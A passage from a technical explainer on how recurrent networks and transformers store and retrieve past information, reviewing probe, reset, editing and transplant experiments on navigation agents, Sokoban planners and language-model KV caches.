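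Kapturowski and colleagues (2019) studied this problem, which they call recurrent state staleness, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, and used the results to improve the training of their agent, R2D2. One remedy they proposed is burn-in, in which the network runs through the first part of the excerpt only to reach a sensible state, then learns from the rest. R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games, but it also differed from earlier agents in other ways, so that figure doesn't measure the harm done by bad starting states. The problem persists in later work. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) describes stored states as growing steadily less accurate as the model learns, and the agents in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* adjust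 the stored states during training.

A recurrent state has meaning only for the weights that produced it. Two agents trained separately on the plain corridor might store "left" in opposite ways. Transplanting a state from one to the other could then fail even if both agents remembered the sign perfectly, unless the recipient had learned to interpret the donor's states.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

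Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained a recipient in this way and also used a form of reset and several probes. Their blind agents had to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. At each step, an LSTM received the coordinates of the goal and the agent's own position and heading, all relative to where the agent had started. The agent could then move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it had up to 2,000 steps to reach the goal.

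Every observation included the agent's position and its goal's position, but the agent had to remember where the walls were. It could not see them and had no collision sensor, so it could discover a wall only by trying to move forward and finding that its position had not changed as expected.

In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes. Their path efficiency was 62.9 per cent, on a measure that counts a failed episode as 0 and a shortest possible path as 100. A simple wall-following algorithm scored only 46 per cent on the same measure, even though the researchers told it which way to turn at each obstacle. A linear probe of the LSTM's state detected whether the last move had ended in a collision with 98 per cent accuracy, and with 96 per cent accuracy when it used only 10 of the state's 3,072 numbers. A collision isn't visible in a single observation,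 so the network must have combined the new position with information from the step before, which requires memory over only one step.

To measure how far back the agents' memory reached, Wijmans and colleagues limited it to the last k observations. At every step, they reset the LSTM's state to zero and fed it those k observations in order before it acted. With k = 1, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until k was about 1,000 steps, over which the agents travelled 89 metres on average.

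This is a reset followed by a partial replay, so the objection about unfamiliar states applies. In training, a zero state always occurred at the starting point, but here it could occur in the middle of a house. Some of the loss at small k may come from this mismatch. To remove it, the researchers also trained agents with a fixed memory limit from the beginning. The largest limit they could train was 256 steps, and those agents still did worse than agents with unlimited memory. The evidence that memories older than 256 steps matter is therefore stronger than the evidence for the figure of 1,000. A limit of k steps also has no effect on episodes shorter than k, so any effect at large k comes entirely from the longest walks, in which the agent probably had the most detours to keep track of.

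The limit shows that the old observations matter, but not what the agent keeps from them. To find out, the researchers let an agent walk from its start to its goal, then gave its final state to a second agent at the same starting point. They had trained this second agent, which had the same design, to navigate with such inherited states. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, against 62.9 per cent for the first. It cut out the first agent's detours and took shortcuts through places where the first agent had never been. The inherited state helped equally on the way back from the goal to the start.

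The inherited memory accounts for about 13 of the 22 points of this gain. In one control, the second agent started from zeros. In another, it inherited the state of an untrained LSTM that the researchers had led along the same path. The real memory beat both controls by 13 points of path efficiency, which puts the controls at about 72 per cent, already well above the first agent. The comparison with the untrained LSTM also shows that a recurrent network has to learn to turn a walk through a house into a useful record of it.

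This experiment is a transplant, but it supports a weaker claim than exchanging states in the corridor would. The second agent learned to use the first agent's states, much as a probe learns to read them. Its shortcuts therefore show that the layout of the house can be recovered in a form that helps with navigation, but not that the first agent relied on that information. The evidence for reliance comes from the memory limit, which doesn't show that the agent relied on the layout in particular.

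Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the final state, covering places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each drawing by dividing the area where the predicted and true free space overlapped by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the state of an untrained LSTM. The drawings often included walls that the agent had never touched. For example, if the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder would add a parallel wall to make a corridor. The researchers acknowledge that the decoder needed its own learned knowledge of what houses look like as well as the agent's memory, so the second wall may not have been stored in the agent's state.

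When the researchers trained decoders to recover the agent's earlier positions, the errors were larger for positions on detours that looped back on themselves. They conclude that the agent forgets these detours, which would also help explain the second agent's shortcuts. This fits the idea that a recurrent network keeps what its task requires, though a decoder's failure is only weak evidence that the information is gone. They also found no convincing evidence of a decodable floor plan in agents with a depth camera, which receive strictly more information but have less reason to remember walls they can see.

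### A plan on a visible board

The puzzle game Sokoban raises the opposite problem, because the whole board is visible at every step. A player moves around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. An ideal player could work out the best move from the board alone.

The agent in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a stack of three convolutional LSTM layers. Each layer's state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The network runs through the stack three times before every move, so information can pass through nine layers of processing. Guez and colleagues introduced the design in 2019 and found that it behaves as if it plans ahead, although it was not explicitly trained to predict the consequences of moves.

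Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the state. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, from which side the agent would next step onto it and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The smallest probe used only the numbers for that square and had 160 parameters. Probes of the same kind did far worse when given the raw board instead. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained similar probes on their own DRC, using difficult levels. The probes scored 86.4 for the boxes and 72.3 for the agent's own path on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed moves and false alarms. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of moves 50 steps before they happened.

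Both teams then edited the plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They tried to make it take the long route by adding the probe's vectors to the state, using the "never" vector on squares along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the agent's route and 200 for a box's route, but each set consists of 25 designs in eight rotated or mirrored versions, so the sample is less varied than it looks. Adding random vectors of similar length succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent of cases for the agent's route and in 4 to 32 per cent for a box's route, depending on the layer.

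Taufeeque and colleagues used about 24,000 data points from standard difficult levels. They also made a more precise edit, moving the state only as far as necessary for the probe's output to reach a chosen value α. If p is the probe's vector and h the state, the new state is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

They set the outputs for the competing directions to zero. An edit succeeded if the agent or the box then moved in the chosen direction. The table compares their results with those of Bush and colleagues and those of a later study of the same kind of network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025).

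| Study and test cases | Success for the agent's path | Success for a box's path |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, 200 handmade levels for each | 90.1 to 98.8% | 56.2 to 80.6% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), 24,000 data points | 7.1% | 49.3% |
| The same study, 8,000 data points, any of the alternative directions | 20.7% | 82.5% |
| *Path Channels* (2025), 10,000 transitions, any alternative direction | 53.2% | 86.3% |

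Edits to the agent's path worked almost every time on the handmade levels and hardly ever on the sampled ones. The two studies also used different networks, edits and definitions of success, so the difference in levels may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains much of it. The handmade levels give the agent a free choice between two routes. On ordinary levels, the agent often has to stand in a particular place to push a box, and *Path Channels* reports that the part of the state that encodes the agent's path affects its moves only when it isn't pushing a box. A success rate from levels designed around one choice is therefore weak evidence of how often that part of the state matters in normal play.

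The edits to box paths failed for a different reason, which is that the network often did not make a push that would have trapped the box. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore added the more generous measure in the third row, which counts an edit as successful if at least one alternative direction works without obviously trapping the box. They also point out that they changed the plan on only one square, and the network may have malfunctioned because this contradicted the old plan still stored for the squares around it. This is the entanglement problem on a larger scale, since a plan consists of many variables that have to agree.

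*Path Channels* got better results by not using probes. Each layer's 32 numbers per square form 32 grids, called channels, and the researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by hand. In many of them, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The researchers argue that earlier probes had lower success rates because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that represent the next action changed the agent's move about 99 per cent of the time, but those channels are so close to the output that this result is almost no evidence about memory.

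### Carried over or recomputed

None of these results shows that the agent remembers its plan from one step to the next. It could work out the whole plan afresh from the board at every step, and a probe would still find the plan in the state each time. The comparison with probes on the raw board shows that the network did the planning rather than the probe, but the network may have done it within the current step. Both Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues report evidence of plans in a ResNet, a type of network with no recurrent state.

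The edits on the handmade levels also don't show whether the agent's plan would persist without further intervention, because Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edits at every step.

Better evidence comes from showing the agent the same board several times before letting it move. A network that started from scratch at each step would arrive at the same plan every time. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps and found that the decoded plan kept getting closer to what the agent later did. The board had not changed, so the improvement must have built on the state from earlier steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that agents sometimes delay in a similar way by walking in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level. While they circled, the plan's F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at matched times in other episodes. Forcing the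 agent to wait for six steps at the beginning removed about 75 per cent of the early circles.

The most direct test is in *Path Channels*. The researchers set the previous value of selected channels to zero and let the network recompute those channels from a single observation and the untouched channels. The network could restore anything it could work out quickly from the board, so only what it had carried over would be missing. Zeroing the 59 channels that hold the plan caused a 57.6 per cent drop in the solve rate, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also zeroed random sets of 37 plan channels, which caused a 41.3 per cent drop.

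So the network does carry its plan over, and it needs to do so on many levels. The recomputation keeps the channels closer to their usual values than switching them off would. But a previous value of zero may still be more unusual for a plan channel than for another channel, which could account for some of the damage.

The network can also revise a plan after storing it. Taufeeque and colleagues could lock the agent into one of two equally good plans, but when they forced a worse plan on it and then stopped intervening, it usually found a better one and followed it. The agent seems to start each step from its existing plan and correct it against the board.

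Swapping states between two runs could separate the contributions of the state and the observation without resetting the state to zero. An experimenter would start both runs on a level with two equally good routes and briefly edit their states to commit each run to a different route. The experimenter would then stop editing, wait a few steps while the boards are still identical, and swap the states. If each run continued along the other's route, the difference between them must have been in the state, because the observations were the same. Varying the wait would measure how long a plan lasts when the board doesn't indicate which route was chosen.

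### One head in a language model

The tests so far involved agents that move through a space, but the same questions arise in the Python sessions that Siems and colleagues used to test whether language models can track shuffled variables. Each print statement reveals only one of the five values, because revealing them all would let the model ignore everything before that point. The number of commands between reveals, like k in the corridor, sets how long the model has to keep track without help.

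Three models were trained on 15,000 sessions, with a reveal after every one to eight commands: DeltaNet with its usual range, DeltaNet with the wider range, and a transformer. Only DeltaNet with the wider range succeeded across five training runs, even on sessions of 128 commands with 16 between reveals, both twice the training maximum.

The researchers also fine-tuned an existing transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on 64-command sessions. When each command swapped two variables, its accuracy fell as the reveals became rarer. When each command could rearrange all five, it didn't learn the task. The commands were all still in its context, but it hadn't learned how to combine them.

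To find where the successful model did its tracking, Siems and colleagues recorded the write strength β in every head during sessions of 512 commands. Many heads had values above 1, but only head 3 in layer 12 consistently had values near 2, the setting that reverses a stored value. Its keys also varied along far fewer dimensions than those of any other head, as one would expect if it used them for a small set of repeated swaps. This evidence is only correlational, so the researchers then gradually scaled down β in each head of layer 12, one head at a time, until that head could no longer reverse a stored value. The model's accuracy fell sharply when they did this to head 3 and stayed the same when they did it to any other head in the layer.

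The unaffected heads are a good control for general damage because they received the same treatment. The researchers conclude that head 3 alone enables the model to track state, but the intervention supports the slightly narrower claim that no other head in layer 12 needs the wider range for this task. Heads in other layers might still contribute, for example by preparing the keys that head 3 uses.

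Scaling β also differs from all four tests in the corridor because it changes the rule for updating the state, not the state's content. It shows that the model needs head 3's ability to reverse values, but not that head 3's matrix stores the current order of the variables. A transplant could test this. Researchers would run two sessions that shuffle the variables differently and then continue with identical commands. Just before the identical commands begin, they would copy head 3's matrix from one session into the other, then check which session's value the model predicts at the next print statement.

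## How attention looks up the past in a cache

In a transformer, unlike in a recurrent network, attention may fail to retrieve information the agent needs even when the stored keys and values haven't faded or been overwritten.

### One lookup

Each attention layer has several heads, and each head does its own lookup. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. At position t it then computes

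αᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

oₜ = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

The sums run over all positions up to t. The match score between the current query and key i is qₜ·kᵢ / √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢ that sum to 1, and the output oₜ is the weighted average of the values. The layer passes the outputs of all its heads through one more learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

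Suppose the plain corridor is much longer than ten cells. At the junction, the agent's query has a match score of 8 with the key stored at the sign and 0 with every other key. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1, with 100 other positions in the cache the sign's weight is 2,981 / 3,081, or 0.97. The head returns almost exactly the sign's value. The weight is the same whether the sign was three cells ago or ninety, unless the model's encoding of position changes the score.

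Among 10,000 other positions, the same score gives the sign a weight of 2,981 / 12,981, or 0.23. Among a million, the weight is 0.003. This is called dilution, and it differs from the decay of a recurrent state because the stored key and value do not change. A query with a score of 12.6 would bring the weight among 10,000 positions back to 0.97. Each hundredfold increase in length requires the score to rise by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, to keep the same weight.

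If all the empty cells store the same value, dilution still leaves the outputs for "left" and "right" differing by 23 per cent of the original difference, which later layers may be able to use. In ordinary text, the other 77 per cent of the weight would go to a mixture of unrelated content. If scores are bounded, the weights must approach a uniform distribution as the context gets longer. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) therefore replaces the softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. Many models also have attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of weight without being relevant. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that a sink that takes half the weight does more harm in a long context, where more tokens have to share the other half.

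Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a model with 600 million parameters. They trained it to read a collection of documents followed by a question, then generate the code of the document that answers the question. In one layer, the right document's contribution to the attention output was 0.91 times as long as the whole output vector with 500 documents, but only 0.01 times as long with 10,000. The whole output had shrunk by only 36 per cent, so later layers received a vector made almost entirely from wrong documents. Accuracy on web-search questions fell from 95.8 to 0.2 per cent.

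Some failures happened after a head had found the right document. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in that layer gave the right document its highest score for 33 per cent of questions, but the model answered only 18.8 per cent correctly. Multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy at 10,000 documents to about 17 per cent. Passing only the 256 highest-scoring documents to the later layers raised it to 18.8 per cent.

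These repairs support the diagnosis, but dilution explains only part of the fall. A conventional search model also dropped, from 95.5 to 20.2 per cent, even though it compares the question with each document separately and so has no softmax over the collection. Many of the added documents were near misses, which made the task harder. The attention model had also been trained on collections of only 256 documents.

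### What the cache stores

In a language model, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Later tokens therefore can't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software can compute them once and keep them in a store called the KV cache. In a first pass called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. Each token it generates afterwards adds one key and one value per key-value head in every attention layer. The cache doesn't need old queries, because each new step uses only the current position's query.

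The size per token is simple to work out. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, lists 32 layers and 8 key-value heads for the version with 8 billion parameters, and each key or value has 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a token takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 16 = 1,048,576 bits

or 131 kilobytes, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. The token itself carries at most 17 bits. After about 290 tokens, this cache is larger than the 38-megabyte recurrent state calculated earlier for a model with 36 layers. At 131,072 tokens it takes up 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's weights.

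Designers can make the cache grow more slowly. This Llama 3 model has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each stored key and value, which cuts the cache to a quarter of the size. Tan and colleagues note that with this kind of sharing, the cache still grows linearly with the number of tokens. In Google's Gemma 3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens and can drop older entries, which limits how large their part of the cache grows.

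### The cache adds nothing to the text

Although the cache holds a million bits per token, none of it is private, because anyone with the model and the text can rebuild it by running prefill again. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the cache "carries no additional information". Each layer's keys and values are a fixed function of the residual stream that enters it, and the residual stream at the bottom is just the tokens converted into vectors, so everything in the cache follows from the text and the weights. The researchers generated 30 tokens with and without a cache in six models of up to 4 billion parameters, always choosing the most probable token, and got identical text.

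That holds only up to rounding. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) made the same comparison with 16-bit numbers on school mathematics problems, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and up to 128 generated tokens. The two texts diverged in every case, even when the model always chose the most probable token. With and without a cache, the model adds up the same numbers in different orders, so the sums can round differently, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. With 32-bit numbers, the token differences disappeared. Chodavarapu and Xu call cached inference "fundamentally non-equivalent" to recomputation, and the difference matters to anyone who needs reproducible output. But their 32-bit result suggests that the cache adds rounding error, not information about the past.

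In the number game, a model has to think of a number without writing it down. If a transformer did settle on 42 internally, the preceding text would already determine that choice, and rerunning the model on the same text would produce 42 again, apart from rounding differences. Random sampling affects the cache only through the sampled tokens, which are part of the text.

A recurrent state is also a function of everything the network has received, but a recurrent agent usually discards its observations, whereas a transformer's text normally remains available. The equivalence between cache and text also requires an unaltered cache. If the software deletes the sign from the text and the sign's entries from the cache, but keeps the entries of the later cells, those entries may still contain the direction. Running prefill on the shortened text would not reproduce it.

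### Records and results

Those later entries can contain the direction because a cache entry may hold information about more than its own token. In the first layer, the key and value at a position depend only on the token there and possibly on its position. From the second layer on, they can also include information that lower layers gathered from earlier tokens. The entry at a switch in cell five might therefore record that cell five contained a switch, or hold a result computed there from everything before it, such as "the correct direction is now right", or both. Only experiments can show what a trained model has stored.

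A stored result saves later positions from going back over the evidence, but it can become outdated. If cell seven contains another switch, the model can't revise the entry from cell five. It has to compute a new result at cell seven, and the old one stays in the cache, where an imprecise query could still retrieve it. A recurrent network can overwrite the old direction, but then it has no copy to return to.

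Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 and Olsson and colleagues studied further in 2022, continue text that has occurred before by combining a stored result with a simple record. Suppose a story mentions "Captain Ortega" and, pages later, "Captain" appears again. When the model first processed "Ortega", a head in a lower layer attended to the previous position and added to the residual stream the information that the preceding word was "Captain". A higher layer included this information in the key for "Ortega". At the second "Captain", the induction head's query matches the keys of words that followed "Captain", so the head reads the value at "Ortega" and raises the probability that "Ortega" comes next. The circuit requires at least two layers because the key must contain information that a lower layer computed.

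Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a more flexible retrieval circuit in three language models. They gave the models short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. They then asked what Bob believes the bottle contains.

In a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token, alongside the content the model may need to recall, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token where the lookup happens. The pointer forms the query and the address forms the key, and they match because they come from the same source. An induction head needs only one copy, since the repeated word provides the query.

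The reference information in these stories is the order in which things appear. At the word "beer", the model stores markers for the first character and the first object as the address, and a marker for the first drink as the payload. At the end of the question, it has pointers to the first character and the first object. One lookback uses these pointers to retrieve the marker for the first drink, and a second uses that marker to retrieve the word "beer".

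Transplants at the last token of the prompt support this sequence in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. The researchers copied in the residual stream from a run on another story, which had different drinks and the characters in the opposite order. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model gave the other drink from its own story, so the copied vector must have contained a pointer to a place in the story rather than the name of a drink. From about layer 56, the same transplant made the model name the drink from the other story, so the lookup had already taken place by then. All 80 test cases were ones the model answers correctly, so they show how it succeeds but not how often.

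Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn lookbacks because the story comes before the question. Labelling facts where they appear takes less work than preparing an answer to every question that might follow.

### Why repeated updates run out of layers

The drinks in these stories don't change once the characters have poured them. Facts that change are harder for a transformer to track because of how information moves between layers. The attention module in layer five reads keys and values computed from the output of layer four, so it can't read anything that layer five or a higher layer produced at an earlier position.

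Some states depend on the one before, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), such as a direction that changes with each switch. If a model works out the direction after the first switch in layer four and needs one more layer for each later switch, a model with 32 layers reaches its last layer at the 29th switch. A longer cache doesn't help, because every new position has the same 32 layers. Some models gain depth by running a block of layers repeatedly, but Mozer and colleagues argue that this only raises the limit, because each new state must still be computed at a greater depth than the last.

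A result that forms in a deep layer can also come too late for the lower layers that process later words, even when many layers remain above it. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation about Fred, who takes the day off work, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice for a river bank, but when asked whether he would find a cash machine at this bank, it called that "highly likely". The researchers connect this reversal to measurements that Lepori and colleagues made in a different model, Gemma 2 9B. In that model's lower layers, the vector at "bank" mixed both meanings, and only deeper layers resolved it to the river meaning. When the model processes later words, its lower layers can read only the mixed version, and they may link "bank" to cash machines before the deeper layers retrieve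 the river meaning.

The conversation is weak evidence for this explanation. The model's first answer included the words "river bank", so even the lowest layers could read the correct meaning in the text. Mozer and colleagues also report that the model sometimes answered correctly and that newer models make this error much less often. The measurements inside Gemma are better evidence, because Lepori and colleagues linked later mistakes to cases where the model settled on a meaning late. Writing a result down lets the bottom layer read it, which is how written reasoning gets around the depth limit.

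### Combining updates in parallel

The depth limit applies to a model that computes each state from the one before, which is often unnecessary. In the switch corridor, each cell either keeps the direction or reverses it, and a transformer can combine these effects in pairs, then in fours, and so on, much as a computer combines the updates of a linear recurrent layer.

Suppose the sign shows "left" and there are switches in cells three, six and seven. The table shows each step of the computation at the junction in cell ten. Each lookup retrieves a result that an earlier cell computed for its stretch and combines it with the junction's result.

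| Lookup | Result retrieved | Stretch now covered | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 9: keep | cells 9 to 10 | keep |
| 2 | cells 7 to 8: reverse | cells 7 to 10 | reverse |
| 3 | cells 3 to 6: keep | cells 3 to 10 | reverse |
| 4 | cells 1 to 2: "left" | cells 1 to 10 | "right" |

Four lookups cover up to 16 cells, and each further lookup doubles the number of cells covered. In the same corridor, passing the direction from switch to switch could take eight layers. The doubling method also works when order matters, as in the puzzle with five cups, as long as the model stores the combined rearrangement for each stretch and merges the stretches in the right order.

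Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can do this for every regular language. A regular language is a set of sequences that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can recognise by reading from left to right, so the result includes both the switches and the cups. For sequences of length n, their construction needs

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. It uses four layers per doubling instead of one partly because the model also has to work out which positions to combine. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 steps and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.) At 32 layers, this is only about twice what a chain of one update per layer could manage. At 80 layers, the advantage is enormous.

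The proof rules out dilution by assuming that attention puts all its weight on the best-matching positions. It also relies on the combined update being small enough to store. This update is one bit for the switches and one of 120 rearrangements for the cups, but storing an arbitrary update to a state with a million possible values would take a table with a million entries.

Mozer and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that a solution can be constructed, not that a model would learn it. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained models, on a version of the cup task restricted to half of the 120 rearrangements. The models had 6 to 24 layers and saw 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 steps. The researchers measured how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. Doubling that distance took 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the proof. On their fitted line, a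 24-layer model stays that accurate for about 310 steps.

So training can find solutions that use depth efficiently, though the match in growth rates doesn't prove that the models learned this construction. The figures also come from the best of several training runs at each depth, on a task that supplied the correct state at every step. Ordinary text seldom supplies the state, so a language model may not learn the same method.

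### What the cache holds in cell five

An agent that takes the shortcut waits until the junction to count the switches and doesn't compute the direction before then. One head looks up the sign, while another spreads its weight evenly over all the cells. If the value is 1 at a switch and 0 elsewhere, three switches in ten cells give an average of 0.3. The feedforward network then has to turn this average into "odd" or "even" and reverse the sign if the count is odd. This takes very few layers but doesn't scale well. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, one more switch changes the average by only 0.001, which is less than the gap of 0.002 to 0.004 between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near one half.

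An agent could turn correctly with any of these methods, but the cache at cell five would contain different information. If the agent passes the direction from switch to switch or merges stretches, some layer's entries there can contain the current direction. If it counts at the junction, the cache at cell five contains only the sign and the switches passed so far. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that language models tracking the contents of boxes do something closer to counting at the junction, gathering the relevant facts in parallel once the question arrives.

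## Tests of attention-based memory: blocking, editing and transplanting cache entries

When researchers swap a recurrent agent's state in cell five, they swap everything the agent has kept. The attention agent keeps separate cache entries for each cell instead of a single vector. Swapping the whole cache would teach researchers almost nothing, because the text determines the cache and the agent would behave as if it had walked the other corridor. A useful test must therefore change some entries but not others.

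Probes have a similar problem. If a probe on the residual stream in cell five fails to distinguish "left" from "right", the attention agent may still look up the direction when it reaches the junction. A failed probe at the latest position shows at most that the model hasn't copied the information to that position.

### Probing for the contents of seven boxes

In Tang and colleagues' stories, the first sentence places objects in seven boxes, and later sentences add objects, remove them or move them between boxes. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream at this last "the", mainly in CodeLlama-13B. For each of 100 possible objects, a global probe predicted which of the seven boxes held it, if any. A local probe predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the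 unfinished sentence. Most of the 100 objects are absent from any given story, so guessing "absent" is usually right. The researchers therefore also scored the probes on the mentioned objects alone.

On those objects, the global probes stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). Other probes detected with high accuracy whether the story had mentioned an object. So at the last token, the model has the contents of one box and a rough list of what the story mentioned, but no readable record of where everything is.

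The contents of the other boxes could still be in earlier cache entries, so Tang and colleagues tried to decode a box's updated contents at the words that describe an operation on it, but could not. They also tested whether the model applies the operations one after another as it moves up through the layers at the last token. If it did, probes for the box's earlier contents should do best in lower layers and probes for its final contents in higher ones. Both did best in about the same layers. Tang and colleagues concluded from these results that the models gather the facts only when a question is asked. But a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, and the model could also spread a box's contents over several positions.

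Stronger support comes from failures that their account predicts. A model that only gathers facts at the end needs some way to handle "Remove the jar from Box 2". The researchers found that the model attaches a signal called a remove tag to the word "jar" in that sentence, which makes "jar" a less likely answer later. Probes could read the tag at both the object's name and the box number. When the researchers erased it at the object's name in an early layer, the model listed the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect. The tag that affects the answer is therefore attached to the object, whichever box the sentence names.

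This makes no difference in the original stories, where each object occurs only once. The researchers wrote 300 new prompts for each of three situations where it does make a difference. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out.

| Story | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 still contains the hat | 84% | 49% |
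| Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 still contains a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 contains the peach | 62% | 1% |

In the first two situations, erasing the tag in a single layer brought the object back in 59 to 74 per cent of the models' failures. In the third, it did so in only 24 per cent of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to put two operations in the right order.

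Accuracy on the original stories would not have revealed any of these failures. However, the failures don't all fit the explanation equally well. The first situation contains an impossible instruction, and a human reader might also assume it was meant to say Box 3. And since Llama-3.1-70B almost never loses the peach, it cannot be relying only on a tag that suppresses the object everywhere.

### Changing one field in a stored prompt

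Interventions on the cache can show directly which entries a decision depends on. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint from the company Pine AI, starts from a practical problem in software for language-model agents. This software saves time by reusing the cache for a long prompt. If one detail in the prompt changes, updating only the entries for that detail would take little computation.

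A typical prompt in these experiments instructs a customer-support agent. A field near the top gives the user's role, either "verified_admin" or "suspended_user". A rule below it allows refunds for the first role and requires the agent to escalate the case for the second. About thirty irrelevant rules follow, then a list of tools, a refund request and an instruction to choose the next action. The field's value takes up two of the prompt's roughly 958 tokens.

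Li let the model process the prompt with the old value, replaced some of its cache entries with entries for the new value, and measured how far the decision moved. This was measured by recovery, the usual score for transplants, which is 0 for the old cache and 1 for a clean prefill with the new value. In a made-up example, the model's preference for the newly correct action is −4 with the old cache and +6 after a clean prefill. An edit that leaves the preference at −4.28 has a recovery of −0.28 / 10 = −0.028, so it moved the decision very slightly in the wrong direction.

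| Cache | Entries for the field | Entries after the field | Recovery in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cache | old | old | 0, by definition |
| Only the field updated | new | old | −0.028 |
| Everything after the field recomputed too | new | new | 1.0 |
| Clean prefill | new | new | 1, by definition |

The 1.0 in the third row is only a check on the method. Entries before the field cannot depend on it, so recomputing everything from the field onwards gives the same cache as a clean prefill. The −0.028 is the surprising result, because the model could look up the new value in the cache, but its decision still followed the old one.

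Li proposes that the model applies the rule to the field during prefill and stores the conclusion at later positions, especially at punctuation and line breaks. The final position then reads these stored conclusions, which Li calls notes, instead of the field. Li tested this against a simpler explanation, that the later entries contain copies of the old value and the model applies the rule to a copy at the end. The test kept the field the same and changed one word in the rule, so that the same user went from allowed to forbidden. Transplanting the entries after the changed word carried over the entire change in the decision, with recoveries of 0.998 to 1.009 in three models, while transplanting the changed word's own entries had almost no effect.

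The later entries must therefore contain more than a copy of the field. A further experiment suggests that they also contain more than a copy of the changed rule word. Li used all four combinations of field value and rule word and calculated the average difference between "allowed" and "forbidden" runs at a later position. Each field value and each rule word is equally common on both sides, so a copy of either one would cancel out. Inserting this difference into a run in Llama-3.1-8B recovered 0.22 to 0.23 of the decision, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. It recovered 0.10 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.07 in Mistral-7B.

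In another test, Li left the field unchanged and replaced the later entries with entries from a run that had reached the opposite conclusion. The decision followed this false note and contradicted the visible field, with a recovery of about 1. This is weaker additional evidence than it may seem, because the field-only edit produced much the same mixture of a field that implies one action and later entries that imply the other. A better control used donor runs with different inputs. When the donor had reached the same conclusion, replacing all the later entries barely changed the decision. When the donor had reached the opposite conclusion, replacing only the note positions moved the decision 68 to 82 per cent of the way, and replacing all the other later positions moved it 18 to 32 per cent.

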